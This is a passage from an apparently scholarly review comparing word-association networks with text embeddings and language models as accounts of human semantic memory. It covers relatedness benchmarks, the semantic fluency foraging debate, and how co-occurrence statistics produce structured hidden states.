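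The best evidence for the retrieval view is the choice rule. Adding it let BEAGLE predict most of the asymmetry in human associations, when before it had predicted none, without any change to its stored representation. But an adjustable rule can also hide a bad model's flaws by compensating for errors in what it stores. A fairer test would fit the rule's settings on one set of cues and score the model on another.

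Some answers marked wrong may still reflect real connections in meaning. Lin and colleagues point out that the Edinburgh participants answered "table" only with words related to furniture, although a table is also a way of setting out information. A program that answered "figure" or "appendix" would therefore score nothing, even though most of those participants would have known the connection.

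## Which network better predicts human judgments of meaning

An association network has an advantage at predicting which words people say in answer to a cue, because it is built from such answers, so that test can't show whether associations or text are the better guide to meaning in general. Researchers therefore compare the two on other tasks, mostly ratings of how close two words are in meaning. Associations clearly outperformed text in the Dutch comparison, and for years they did so in English too. Newer language models have closed most of the gap in English, but the results for German and for emotional tone are less clear.

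### Eight sets of English judgments

De Deyne and colleagues built two models from text and two from word associations. The text models, built from 2.16 billion words, were a co-occurrence table with PPMI weights and a set of word2vec embeddings. The association models, built from about 267 responses to each of 10,014 words, were a PPMI table and a version of that table that used random walks to add indirect paths. They scored word pairs by cosine similarity in all four models.

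The researchers compared these scores with eight sets of human judgments. Five are ratings of relatedness, which is high for "cup" and "coffee" as well as for "cup" and "mug". Two are ratings of similarity, which is high only for "cup" and "mug". SimLex-999 is the stricter of these two because its raters judged similarity from the start, whereas the other set consists of pairs from WordSim-353 that other people later picked out as similar. For the eighth set, 40 native speakers saw three nouns at a time, such as "cloud", "tennis" and "surgeon", and chose the two most related. The researchers drew these nouns almost at random, so most of the 100 "remote triads" contain no obvious pair.

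The table gives rank correlations, which measure how well a model puts the pairs in the same order as people do.

| Judgments | Text, counts | Text, word2vec | Associations, counts | Associations, random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353, related pairs | .67 | .70 | .77 | .82 |
| WordSim-353, similar pairs | .74 | .79 | .84 | .87 |
| MTURK-771 (relatedness) | .67 | .71 | .81 | .83 |
| SimLex-999 (similarity) | .37 | .43 | .70 | .68 |
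| Radinsky2011 (relatedness) | .75 | .78 | .74 | .79 |
| RG1965 (relatedness) | .78 | .83 | .93 | .95 |
| MEN (relatedness) | .75 | .79 | .85 | .87 |
| Remote triads | .65 | .52 | .62 | .74 |
| Mean | .67 | .69 | .78 | .82 |

The random walk beats both text models on every dataset, although its lead on Radinsky2011, which has 137 pairs, is only .01. Tuning does not explain the advantage, because De Deyne and colleagues tried many settings for the text models and kept the best. The association counts have no settings to adjust, and the random walk used a damping value similar to that in earlier studies.

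The largest gap by far is on SimLex-999, which tests similarity. De Deyne and colleagues argue that relatedness plays a larger role than similarity in human thought, and that people's similarity ratings are less reliable. If they are right, the random walk's largest lead is also its least important. But the random walk still leads without SimLex-999, with a mean of .84 compared with .73 for word2vec.

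The plain association counts score .62 on the remote triads, behind the text counts at .65, and are slightly behind both text models on Radinsky2011. The triads are probably hard for them because two distantly related words may share no responses, so their cosine is zero. In two billion words of text, almost any two common words share some contexts. The random walk adds the missing connections from indirect paths, which raises the triad score to .74.

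Sparse data also explain much of the change in scores when the researchers keep only each participant's first response. The mean for the association counts drops from .78 to .67, which is also the mean for the text counts, so the plain association network's lead over the plain text network depends entirely on second and third responses. The random walk drops only from .82 to .78, because indirect paths make up for missing links, as they did in the Dutch data. Older collections, which asked for one response, show a similar pattern. The Edinburgh data score .65 with counts and .74 with random walks, and the South Florida data .65 and .77. On the same words, the three-response data score .78 with counts and at least .81 with random walks.

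These results don't show whether the later responses help because they add more data or because they are more varied. Comparing one response each from 300 people with three responses each from 100 people would distinguish these explanations.

More text helped much less. Ready-made GloVe embeddings averaged .64 after training on 6 billion words and .70 after training on 840 billion, 140 times as much text.

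### Emotional tone, concreteness and age of acquisition

A network can also contain information about single words. If the nearest neighbors of "funeral" are words that people find unpleasant, "funeral" is probably unpleasant too. Vankrunkelsven, Verheyen and colleagues (2018) tested this idea on 2,831 Dutch words in *Predicting Lexical Norms*. For each word, they found the most similar other words in a network, averaged those words' ratings to predict the word's own rating, and compared the prediction with the rating people gave. They tried between 1 and 100 neighbors and reported the best result for each source.

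They predicted five properties of words: valence (how pleasant a word is), arousal (how exciting or calm it is), dominance (how powerful or weak it is), concreteness, and the age at which people think they learned it. The text network linked words by their grammatical relations, as in the earlier Dutch comparison.

| Property | Correlation, associations | Correlation, text | Association model's errors that text explains | Text model's errors that associations explain |
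|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | .91 | .78 | 2% | 22% |
| Arousal | .84 | .73 | 3% | 18% |
| Dominance | .84 | .66 | 2% | 26% |
| Age of acquisition | .71 | .64 | 8% | 17% |
| Concreteness | .87 | .87 | 6% | 6% |

Word associations predict the three emotional properties clearly better than text does, and adding text to them barely improves the predictions. A likely reason is that opposites appear in similar contexts, so a text model may count "bad" among the neighbors of "good". Averaging over such neighbors pulls predictions toward the middle of the scale.

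The two sources predict human judgments of concreteness equally well. This is consistent with the argument about yellow bananas, since a model can represent a banana as a physical object without representing its color.

English associations predicted the emotional properties about as well as Dutch ones, once Vankrunkelsven and colleagues allowed for less reliable English ratings. The English associations did worse on age of acquisition, with a correlation of .59. The researchers maintain that associations predict this property no worse than text does, but their review of earlier work includes an English text model that reached .72, though on a different list of words.

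In later work with better embeddings, text has a clear lead in predicting age of acquisition. For *Probing the contents of semantic representations from text, behavior, and brain data*, Hussain, Mata and colleagues (2024) assembled psychNorms, a collection of 292 sets of word ratings and other measures. They tested how well lists of numbers from different sources could predict each set. Ten of the sources were text embeddings, and ten came from behavior, including free associations and direct ratings. They scored the predictions by $R^2$, the share of the variation between words that a prediction accounts for.

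The best text source outperformed the best behavioral source by .27 on age of acquisition and .19 on familiarity, but the behavioral source did better on dominance (by .15), arousal (.08) and valence (.07). Small World of Words was the strongest behavioral source overall, even though it is far smaller than the text corpora.

Almost any second source improves a prediction a little, so Hussain and colleagues compared adding behavioral data to a text embedding with adding another text embedding. The behavioral data, from Small World of Words, improved predictions more for dominance (by .08), arousal (.07) and valence (.05). The second text embedding improved them more for familiarity and age of acquisition (.04 each). Associations therefore supply emotional information that a second embedding of the same generation does not.

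The German data from April 2026 are mostly consistent with this. Aeschbach and colleagues predicted seven kinds of word rating and got an average $R^2$ of .60 from associations, .67 from the text embedding fastText, and .72 from both together. fastText's higher average came mainly from ratings of concreteness and age of acquisition. Using both sources is the practical choice for predicting word ratings.

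### Embeddings from newer language models

The text models in these comparisons, which give each word one fixed embedding, are now outdated. The German study also includes a newer text model, BGE-M3, which uses the same type of neural network as a language model but produces embeddings instead of text. The average correlations across six sets of relatedness and similarity judgments were as follows.

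| Source | Average correlation, German |
|---|---|
| Associations, compressed by singular value decomposition | .73 |
| Associations, random walk | .71 |
| BGE-M3 | .52 |
| fastText | .49 |

Aeschbach and colleagues conclude that associations estimate relatedness better than much larger text models do, including modern ones. However, they gave BGE-M3 each word on its own, and such models learn mostly from whole sentences. Dirk Wulff, a member of the team, had already studied the effect of context with Tikhomirova. Their paper, *Where meaning lives* (2026), tested ten models, including BGE-M3, on 58 word properties. They presented each word alone, in the question "What is the meaning of the word ...?", and in 50 sentences from the web. Context improved the predictions for every property, and the final layer, which many researchers use by default, was never the best.

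In *One Word Is Not Enough*, Ranjan (2025) tested seven embedding models on three English benchmarks, first with bare words and then with short prompts such as "Represent the semantic concept: dog". The prompts raised voyage-3's correlation on SimLex-999 from −.07 to .59. BGE-large-en, an English relative of the BGE-M3 model in the German study, gained about .08 on all three benchmarks. If BGE-M3 gained as much in German, its average would rise to about .60, and the gap would be smaller than the German study reports but still substantial.

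In English, the gap between association models and text-based models has nearly closed. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, with that one prompt for every word, scored .65 on SimLex-999, .81 on WordSim-353 and .86 on MEN. A model from Cohere scored .69 on SimLex-999. The association models had scored .70 on SimLex-999, .82 and .87 on the two parts of WordSim-353, and .87 on MEN. These figures are not strictly comparable, because De Deyne and colleagues left out word pairs missing from their data, and Ranjan chose the best of eight prompts by their test scores. Still, neither problem is probably large enough to hide a gap the size of the old one.

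A large language model has matched the SimLex-999 ratings more closely. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the hidden states of LLaMA3-70B, a model from 2024. They gave the model several definitions with the matching words, then a new definition, and took the hidden state from which it would predict the next word. Cosines between these hidden states correlated with the ratings at .78, compared with .46 for fastText. The model had been trained only to predict text, so later training on human ratings did not contribute to its score.

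The definitions gave LLaMA an advantage that no association network had. A definition of "bat" specifies whether the word means the animal or the club and usually names the category, which is close to what SimLex-999 measures. The result therefore shows that a text-trained model can match these judgments very well with the right input, but it is a weak basis for ranking LLaMA above association networks.

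Models still differ from people where appearance matters. Xu and colleagues also predicted which of three pictured objects people would choose as the odd one out. LLaMA was right 52% of the time and fastText 43%. Chance is 33%, and disagreement between people limits accuracy to about 68%. LLaMA was least accurate when people relied on color or texture. The cause may be the same as with the yellow banana, but the participants saw photographs, which show details that a word leaves open. A model could encode the usual color of a mug and still fail to predict a choice that depends on the mug in the picture.

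The main gap in the evidence is that none of these studies compares a large language model with associations on valence, arousal or dominance, the dimensions of emotional tone where associations had their most consistent lead. There is indirect evidence that newer language models are closer than older ones to people's ratings of meaning in general. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026), five language models rated 766 words on ten dimensions, and DeepSeek-v3 and three versions of GPT-4 matched 20 human raters better than GPT-3.5 did. That comparison did not include an association network.

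The English results support the text view's claim that text contains enough information to reproduce people's judgments of similarity. They give little support to plain co-occurrence networks, which still perform much worse. They also strengthen the objection about learning, because LLaMA3-70B learned from over 15 trillion tokens. At the reading and listening rates in Landauer and Dumais's paper, a person would need more than a million years to take in that much text.

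### The shared-method objection

Ratings and associations both come from people, so part of the advantage of associations may come from the similarity between the two tasks. Someone who rates "cup" and "mug" may call related words to mind for each, as they would in an association task. Someone who rates how pleasant "funeral" is may draw on the same feeling that would make them answer "sad". If so, the correlations are high partly because the tasks are alike. Jones and colleagues called this the Turk problem.

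The association task itself has some effect on people's answers. Playfoot and Burysek (2024), in *Word association task responses prime associations in subsequent trials*, found that people were more likely to answer "rain" to "acid" if they had just answered "umbrella" to "parasol". But the effect disappeared when the two cues were not consecutive, and showing cues in random order would spread it thinly over many words. It therefore seems unlikely to produce a large lead for association networks on rating tasks.

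Vankrunkelsven and colleagues accept that associations and ratings may share some processes, such as retrieval from memory. They reply that this should help associations predict every kind of rating, including concreteness, where associations only tied with text. Their reply holds up after correcting for unreliable ratings. Associations then predict valence and concreteness about equally well, at roughly .91 each, so their advantage on valence arises because text predicts it poorly. This is a good argument against a general advantage for human data, but it does not rule out a narrower one, in which people have the same emotional reaction to a word in both tasks.

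The English benchmarks also count against the idea that data predict human judgments better simply because they come from people. Association counts based on first responses alone did no better than text counts. Sparse data could have cancelled out an advantage, but human origin alone is clearly not enough to make association counts the better predictor.

Vankrunkelsven and colleagues also cite a later experiment by De Deyne's group, which added visual and emotional information to both kinds of model. The additions improved the text model's predictions of relatedness but did not change the association model's, as one would expect if associations already contained that information. But if the emotional information comes from human ratings, the experiment reintroduces the disputed method.

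#### Brain activity and response times

The objection would be much weaker if associations also predicted something other than judgments, such as brain activity. In *Independency of Coding for Affective Similarities and for Word Co-occurrences*, Liuzzi, Meersmans and colleagues (2023) scanned 22 people while they read or heard 66 Dutch nouns, which they sometimes repeated aloud. The researchers then checked whether nouns with similar meanings produced similar patterns of activity, measuring similarity of meaning first with word2vec and then with a random walk on associations.

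Both measures matched activity around the superior temporal sulcus, a groove in the side of the brain important for understanding speech. The association map extended further, covering about three times the volume on the left side, but a larger map does not prove a better fit. When Liuzzi and colleagues controlled for associations, the text effect vanished. However, the two measures correlate at .46, and the researchers say they cannot tell which one drives the result.

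One comparison in the same study is circular. Emotional similarity between the nouns correlated at .31 with the association measure and only .07 with the text measure. But earlier researchers had estimated the emotional scores from a smaller set of ratings by averaging over neighbors in the association network, so some of the .31 correlation comes from how the scores were calculated.

Hussain and colleagues, by contrast, found that similarities from brain and eye-tracking data correlated more with those from text (.09 on average) than with those from behavior (.03). Brain data do not yet settle the question, because these correlations are tiny, the brain measures barely agreed even with each other (.12), and most of the data came from people reading or listening to sentences, which may favor text.

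Response times are easier to measure. In a lexical decision task, people see a string of letters and decide as fast as they can whether it is a real word. Aeschbach and colleagues counted how often each German word occurred as a response in their data. Except among first graders, these counts correlated with decision times at between .5 and .6, more strongly than word frequencies from film subtitles did. However, the German subtitle frequencies are unusually poor predictors, and in psychNorms the best text embedding predicted visual lexical decisions with an $R^2$ .18 higher than that of the best behavioral source. Lexical decision times also measure how people recognize single words, so they are weak evidence about relations between words.

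#### How to separate the two readings

Researchers can compare a language model's answers with its hidden states, which is impossible with people. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a free association task and a forced-choice task, in which the model picked the two words most related to a cue from a list of 16. Similarities based on the answers helped to predict similarities between hidden states, even after accounting for standard embeddings and the other models' hidden states. Associations therefore reveal something about what a model stores, which would be unexpected on a pure shared-method account. The forced choices revealed more, so a judgment task may reflect what is stored more closely than free association does, though it is unclear whether this also holds for people.

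In a priming experiment, participants see one word and then decide whether a second string of letters is a word. They tend to respond faster if the two are related, even though they aren't asked to judge meaning. In *Predicting Lexical Priming Effects from Distributional Semantic Similarities*, Günther, Dudschig and Kaup (2016) chose German word pairs by their similarity in an 880-million-word corpus, instead of starting from pairs already known to produce priming. They used two text models, one based on which words appear near each other and one, LSA, based on which documents words appear in. The nearby-word model predicted response times in both experiments, but LSA did so in only one.

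The same design could separate the two explanations if it included associations. Researchers would choose word pairs that an association network and a good text model score differently, leave out words that people give as responses to each other, and collect both similarity ratings and priming times. If the association network predicts ratings better only because associations and ratings share a method, it should lose that advantage on priming times. If it contains knowledge that the text model lacks, it should predict both measures better.

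## Whether an association network is stored knowledge or recorded behavior

Psychologists have argued most directly about what an association network represents in studies of the semantic fluency task, in which a person names as many members of a category as possible in a few minutes. People tend to name animals in bursts. They may type "dog", "cat" and "hamster", pause, then continue with "lion", "giraffe" and "zebra". One team attributed these bursts to a strategy for searching memory. Another team reproduced them with a random walk on an association network, and the first team replied that the network already contained the results of a search.

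### Memory search as foraging

Hills, Jones and Todd (2012), in *Optimal Foraging in Semantic Memory*, compare people in this task to animals looking for food. A bird in a berry bush finds berries more and more slowly, and eventually does better to fly to another bush. A result from ecology, the marginal value theorem, gives the best time to leave. If $g(t)$ is the food gained from a patch in time $t$, and $t_B$ is the average travel time between patches, the overall rate of gain is

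$$R=\frac{g(t)}{t+t_B}$$

This rate is highest when $g'(t)=R$, so the bird should leave when its current rate of gain has fallen to its average rate. In memory, the patches are clusters of related words, and the gain is new words.

Hills and colleagues asked 141 students to type all the animals they could think of in three minutes. The students averaged 36.8 animals, or one every 4.9 seconds. A typical student searching optimally would stop naming pets and switch to another category once finding another pet took longer than about 4.9 seconds. The researchers used an existing list of 22 overlapping categories, such as pets and water animals, to find where each student's answers moved from one category to another.

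The first animal after a switch to a new cluster took longer than the student's average time, and the second took much less than average. Times then rose towards the average as the cluster ran out. For 132 of the 141 students, the time for the last animal before a switch did not differ significantly from their average, and for the other nine it was shorter. Students whose times for this last animal were further from their average named fewer animals, by about five for each second of difference.

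Hills and colleagues then modeled which animal came next, using BEAGLE similarities learned from 400 million words of Wikipedia. The probability of animal $i$ after animal $j$ was

$$P(i\mid j)=\frac{s_{ij}^{\,a}\,f_i^{\,b}}{\sum_k s_{kj}^{\,a}\,f_k^{\,b}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between the two animals, $f_i$ is the frequency of the new one in Wikipedia, and $a$ and $b$ set how much a student relies on each. In the switching model, similarity drops out at every switch, so the student picks the next animal by frequency alone.

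| Model | Median improvement over guessing |
|---|---|
| Similarity only | 70.1 |
| Frequency only | 75.5 |
| Both, no switching | 98.6 |
| Both, switches located by category | 100.1 |
| Both, switches located by dips in similarity | 104.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from combining the two cues, and switching adds little. The best-scoring model also has a built-in advantage because it stops using similarity exactly where similarity would have predicted badly. Both switching models identify switches from the finished list, so neither predicts when a person will switch.

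### A random walk with no switching rule

In *Random Walks on Semantic Networks Can Resemble Optimal Foraging*, Abbott, Austerweil and Griffiths (2015) replaced the text space with the South Florida association network. A simulated walker started at "animal" and followed edges at random for 2,000 steps through the full network of 5,018 words. They recorded each of the network's 165 animals the first time the walker reached it, and used the number of steps since the last new animal as the response time. If the walker went from "dog" to "cat", back to "dog" and then to "mouse", the response time for "mouse" was two steps, counted from "cat".

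The simulation used 141 walks in each of four versions, with or without edge weights and with or without occasional jumps back to "animal". All four versions reproduced the human timing. The first animal in a cluster was slow, the second was fast, and in nearly every walk the time for the last was close to that walk's average. Walks in which the time for the last animal was further from the average also found fewer animals. A similar walk on the BEAGLE similarities did not reproduce the timing, but it did show this relation between the time for the last animal and the number of animals found. The relation is therefore poor evidence that a person is following a strategy.

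Abbott and colleagues attribute the difference to clusters. The 22 categories were clearly visible in the distances between animals in the association network but only faintly in BEAGLE. To test this explanation, they built a minimal model that encoded only which animals shared a category. At each step, the walker moved to another animal in the same cluster with probability $1-p$ and to one outside it with probability $p$, which was enough to produce the timing pattern.

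When a walker rarely leaves a cluster, more and more of its steps land on animals it has already visited. Those repeat visits count toward the time it takes to reach the first animal in the next cluster, so that animal appears slow. The second animal comes quickly because nearly all the animals nearby are new. This pattern makes the walker appear to leave a cluster because it is exhausted, although the walker has no rule for doing so.

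### The reply

Jones and colleagues object that fluency and free association are nearly the same task. Someone listing animals should be about as likely to say "cat" after "dog" as someone given the cue "dog" is to answer "cat". The psychologists who introduced the fluency task in 1944 described it as an extension of word association. As an extreme case, Jones and colleagues imagine a network built from people's lists of animals. A model that followed its links would explain nothing, even though it could reproduce the lists perfectly with no settings to adjust.

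They are concerned about where a model's numbers come from. They do not think it matters whether the model uses a space or a network, since both are tables of numbers for pairs of words. They propose training BEAGLE and a topic model on the same text, then running both search processes on each.

This is a convincing objection to treating the random walk as an explanation of how people search, but it does not show that people need a switching strategy. The South Florida participants gave one response to each cue, so they never had to decide when to leave a cluster. The minimal model also took its clusters from hand-made categories and took only the value of $p$ from the association network.

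### One behavior, two explanations

The same answers can come from a complex search of one graph or a simple search of another. In a hypothetical example, someone who has just said "cat" names a similar animal 80% of the time and otherwise names a common one.

| Next word | By similarity | By frequency | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 60% | 50% | 58% |
| lion | 30% | 10% | 26% |
| cow | 10% | 40% | 16% |

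An experimenter who gave the cue "cat" to many people who use the two-part process and counted their responses would draw a graph with edges of 58, 26 and 16 from "cat" to these words. A plain random walk on that graph gives the same answers as the two-part process on the original similarities. A simple process can therefore succeed on an association network even if the people who produced the data used a more complicated one.

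This substitution works for any process in which the next word depends only on the current word. It does not work in general for a rule that depends on how fast a person has been finding words, as the marginal value theorem's does, because the edges of the graph stay the same throughout the search. Experiments could therefore separate the two accounts. Abbott and colleagues suggest letting people ask for a hint and checking whether they ask when, according to the theorem, they should leave a cluster. Researchers can also inspect the hidden states that produce a language model's answers.

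### Tests on networks learned from text

A random walk can produce the human pattern without any association data. In *Simple Search Algorithms on Semantic Networks Learned from Language Use*, Nematzadeh, Miscevic and Stevenson (2016) took the BEAGLE similarities on which the walk had failed and deleted the links below a threshold. A random walk on the remaining network matched the human timing for some thresholds and walk lengths. In the full space, every animal is linked to every other, so a walk can easily leave a cluster.

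The walks did not match people reliably. Nematzadeh and colleagues tried 36 combinations of threshold and walk length, and at best 19% of the walks on the BEAGLE network matched people in both timing and number of animals. A network built from speech to young children reached 64%, but the program that produced it also received category names, such as "reptile", from a hand-built database, so it did not come from text alone. All the networks that matched people were small worlds, but so were some that did not match.

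Moore (2025) reports a similar result with OpenAI embeddings in a student project, *Optimal Foraging in Memory Retrieval*. A random walk resembled the human data only after Moore added a descriptive sentence to each animal's name, which made the clusters clearer. Together, these experiments are better evidence that memory contains clusters of related animals than of how people move between them.

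*Comparing models of semantic fluency* (Avery and Jones, 2018) came closer to the fair comparison that the 2015 reply had asked for. Avery and Jones ran both search processes on the same BEAGLE data and found the timing pattern with each, although it was weak. They then scored how well each model predicted the animals that individual students named, with a penalty for extra settings. The switching model scored 357 and the random walk 421, where lower is better.

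Avery and Jones conclude that the switching model is clearly superior. But they left out the model that combines similarity and frequency without switching, which did almost as well as the switching models in 2012. The gap also nearly disappeared when they replaced every edge weight with 0 or 1, leaving scores of 432 and 435. Much of the advantage may therefore come from how the switching model uses the weights.

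The original finding about people is also less certain than it first appeared. Arjune and Zemla (2025), in *Foraging Connections*, gave the animal task to 89 students and found that the last animal in a cluster took significantly longer than average, so the students stayed in clusters too long. They also criticize the earlier test for treating the lack of a significant difference as support for the theorem. One person's list contains few switches, so a test on it can easily miss a real difference. They caution that their own method of identifying clusters may have missed some switches.

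### Networks made from word2vec and GloVe

Kajić and Eliasmith (2018), in *Evaluating the psychological plausibility of word2vec and GloVe distributional semantic models*, compared the structure of networks. They took pretrained embeddings for the 5,018 words in the South Florida association data and linked words by cosine similarity. In one version, undirected links joined words whose similarity exceeded a threshold. In another, each word had directed links to its nearest neighbors, as many as it had responses in the association data.

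| Property | South Florida | word2vec | GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path, undirected | 3.04 | 4.24 | 4.61 |
| Longest shortest path, undirected | 5 | 12 | 12 |
| Clustering, undirected | .186 | .325 | .373 |
| Hierarchy, undirected | .76 | −.10 | −.05 |
| Clustering, directed | .187 | .232 | .259 |
| Hierarchy, directed | .75 | .39 | .49 |

The hierarchy figure measures how quickly clustering falls as a word's number of neighbors rises. All the text networks passed the test for small-world structure, but their clustering was too high, and the undirected ones failed the hierarchy test completely. They did better on the distribution of edges, where a truncated power law plausibly fit the undirected networks from both embeddings and people. For the directed text networks, the statistical tests could not identify a best-fitting curve.

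The directed GloVe network was closest to the human network overall, but its number of outgoing links per word came from the human data. The excess clustering agrees with Gruenenfelder and colleagues' results, in which only a mixture of shared context and direct co-occurrence matched the human level of clustering.

Kajić and Eliasmith treat the South Florida network as the standard of psychological plausibility. This assumes that the network's structure reflects stored knowledge. If the structure partly reflects how people choose their responses, a text network could differ from it and still be a good model of what people know.

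### Recovering a known network from answers

Nobody can compare an association network with the true contents of a person's memory, but a simulation can supply a true network to compare it with. Aeschbach, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Measuring individual semantic networks*, started with 13,486 words linked by the cosines between their fastText embeddings, and altered the links to create 250 artificial people. They generated each person's associations with the rule

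$$P(i\mid j)=\frac{w_{ij}^{10}\,f_i}{\sum_k w_{kj}^{10}\,f_k}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the true edge weight and $f_i$ is the word's frequency. The tenth power makes people strongly prefer close neighbors. Between two equally common words, one with a weight of 0.6 is about six times as likely as one with a weight of 0.5. The researchers chose these settings to reproduce the distribution of responses in Small World of Words.

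They also simulated ratings of relatedness, and varied the number and kind of cues and the number of responses. This gave 54 study designs and 135,000 reconstructed networks. They then checked whether the reconstructed networks matched the true network on measures such as average path length and clustering.

| Result | Free association | Relatedness ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Measure within 30% of its true value | 20% of cases | 36% of cases |
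| Correlation of at least .5 with true differences between people | 38% of cases | 62% of cases |

The errors ranged from underestimates of nearly 100% to an overestimate of 7,730%. In free association, the main problem was that two cues seldom share responses, even with 300 responses per cue, so networks based on shared responses had edges that were much too weak. This error is partly a matter of definition, since response overlap and the cosine between embeddings need not be on the same scale. With ratings, averaging repeated answers made weak connections look stronger than they were.

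Estimates of clustering and path length can be wrong in opposite directions, so Aeschbach and colleagues warn that a reconstructed network may misrepresent whether the true network is a small world. They also warn against generalizing from cues on a single topic. This second warning applies to the fluency dispute, where the evidence for clusters comes almost entirely from people naming animals.

Comparisons between people who took the same test were more reliable. Across both tasks, the share of cases that reached the .5 standard rose from 25% with three responses per cue to 68% with 300. But the simulation gave everyone the same search process, so it could not be used to detect when networks differ because of search rather than knowledge. This could happen if older adults search memory differently from younger ones.

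### The problem of group averages

Each simulated person gave up to 300 responses per cue for 1,000 cues, far more than anyone has collected from one real person. Researchers usually pool responses from many people instead. In Small World of Words, each person sees only a tiny share of the cues, so the edges that leave "dog" and those that leave "cat" come largely from different people.

The pooled network may not match any one person's memory. Suppose half the participants answer "python" with "snake" and the other half with "code". A random walk that ignores the direction of edges can then go from "snake" to "code" through "python", even if no participant connects "python" with both. This matters for a theory of search because people search their own memories. Abbott and colleagues' simulated walkers all used the same pooled network, so within each version they differed only by chance,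 whereas real students also know different animals.

Averaging can also distort comparisons between groups. Aeschbach and colleagues cite several studies in which older adults' networks were less connected and less clustered than younger adults'. If older people differ more from one another, pooling their responses would spread them over more words and weaken the edges, even if each person's network were as well connected as a younger person's.

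*Knowledge Representations Derived From Semantic Fluency Data* notes that most fluency researchers also estimate networks for groups, partly because it is hard to collect enough lists from one person. It calls pooling people's lists especially doubtful for those with cognitive impairments, who may be at different stages of impairment. *U-INVITE* presents a method for estimating one person's network from a small amount of fluency data. But any method that infers a network from a list must assume how the person searched memory, so the resulting network cannot by itself show which account of search is right.

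## Co-occurrence networks as models of what a language model has learned

Researchers who study people have to infer a stored network from their answers. Researchers who study a language model can count which words occur together in text, work out what arrangement of hidden states those counts would produce, and compare it with the model's actual hidden states. The counts predict a good deal about where a model places words from the same scale or category, but much less about which facts it can use.

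### How pair counts produce circles and curves

In several language models, the hidden states for the twelve months lie roughly on a circle in calendar order, while those for years lie along an open curve. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive both shapes from co-occurrence. They work with a table that has one entry for every pair of words:

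$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

Here $P_{ij}$, $P_i$ and $P_j$ are the same shares of word pairs as in the formula for PMI. The entry is 0 for two words that occur together as often as they would by chance. For words that occur together twice as often, it is 0.67, close to their PMI of 0.69 with a natural logarithm. The table's entries are therefore close to PMI values, but they always stay between −2 and 2.

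Some of the same researchers had already shown that word2vec approximately learns the strongest patterns in this table. Each pattern is an eigenvector, a list with one number per word that keeps its proportions when multiplied by the table. A pattern's strength is its eigenvalue, the factor by which this multiplication scales the numbers.

A made-up example with the four seasons shows how such a table can produce a circle. Suppose the entry for two seasons depends only on how far apart they are in the year.

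| | spring | summer | autumn | winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spring | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| summer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| autumn | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| winter | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Multiplying the table by (1, 0, −1, 0), which contrasts spring with autumn, gives (0.8, 0, −0.8, 0), the same pattern scaled by 0.8. The pattern therefore has a strength of 0.8, as does (0, 1, 0, −1), which contrasts summer with winter. A chart with these two patterns as its axes puts spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1). The seasons lie on a circle in the right order, although the table contains only pair counts. Of the two remaining patterns, one gives every season the same number, so it does not separate them. The other, (1, −1, 1, −1), has a strength of only 0.2.

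Karkada and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with any number of evenly spaced words on a cycle, as long as co-occurrence depends only on the distance between them. They call this condition translation symmetry. The patterns come in pairs, a cosine and a sine of the time of year. The first pair goes through one cycle per year, the next through two, and so on. In Wikipedia, co-occurrence between months falls off roughly exponentially with the time between them. In that case, and with many words on the cycle, the size of the $n$th pair is

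$$a_n=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ measures how slowly co-occurrence falls off, with half a year counted as a distance of 1. If $\sigma$ is 1, the second pair is about half the size of the first, and the third about a third. The yearly cycle therefore dominates, and a chart of the two strongest patterns shows a circle. A third axis bends the ring into the shape of a potato chip.

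The earliest and latest years in a set are the furthest apart, because years do not wrap around. So the strongest pattern mostly contrasts early years with late ones, and the next contrasts the middle of the period with both ends. Plotting the two against each other gives an open curve like a horseshoe. A weighted sum of several patterns still gives a good estimate of the year, so the curve also contains an ordinary timeline.

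To test these predictions, Karkada and colleagues counted words within 16 positions of each other in 3.37 million Wikipedia articles. They compared the predicted shapes with word embeddings made from the same counts and with hidden states from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, given prompts such as "The month of the year is January". The circle and the open curve appeared in all three. For Gemma, the paper shows charts and similarity tables that look alike but gives no single number for the fit, so it is hard to say how much of Gemma's arrangement the counts explain.

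Some of the differences have clear causes. The word embeddings put "May" out of place because "may" is also a verb, while Gemma distinguishes the two by context. Gemma processes numbers one digit at a time, so its hidden states for 1735, 1835 and 1935 resemble each other in a way that the word counts do not predict. The curve for the word embeddings has kinks at the years of the two world wars because Wikipedia covers those years so heavily that co-occurrence no longer depends only on distance in time.

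The proof applies only to word embeddings, and Gemma learned from far more than Wikipedia. The resemblance supports the idea that pair counts shape a language model's hidden states, but training a model on text with altered counts would give stronger evidence.

### The months without their direct links

Karkada and colleagues altered the table of co-occurrence counts used to make word embeddings. They replaced every entry for a pair of months with the value expected by chance, so the table no longer contained direct evidence about which months belong together. In the resulting embeddings, which had 1,000 numbers per word, the months still formed a circle in the correct order, and the similarities between them closely matched the original month-to-month entries. They describe this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they changed only the table.

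The circle remains because many other words also depend on the time of year. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" occurs more often with "August". Months at similar times of year therefore share many neighbors, even without a link to each other. The change also affects only 144 of the table's 625 million entries, so it hardly alters the table's strongest patterns.

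Karkada and colleagues checked this explanation with much smaller tables. They recovered the circle of months using only the counts between the 12 months and 10 strongly seasonal words, without any month-to-month counts. Adding more seasonal words made the reconstruction more accurate. When they used the number words from "one" to "seventeen" instead, the months came out in no clear order.

The equivalent in a co-occurrence network would be to delete all 66 edges between months and still recover their order from their other neighbors. The arrangement depends on a broad pattern of links, so no single edge matters much. LSA used the same kind of pattern to derive most of its information about a word from data about other words. To predict a language model's hidden states from a graph, researchers should therefore compare whole neighborhoods, since a missing edge is poor evidence that the model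 treats two words as unrelated.

### Category hierarchies

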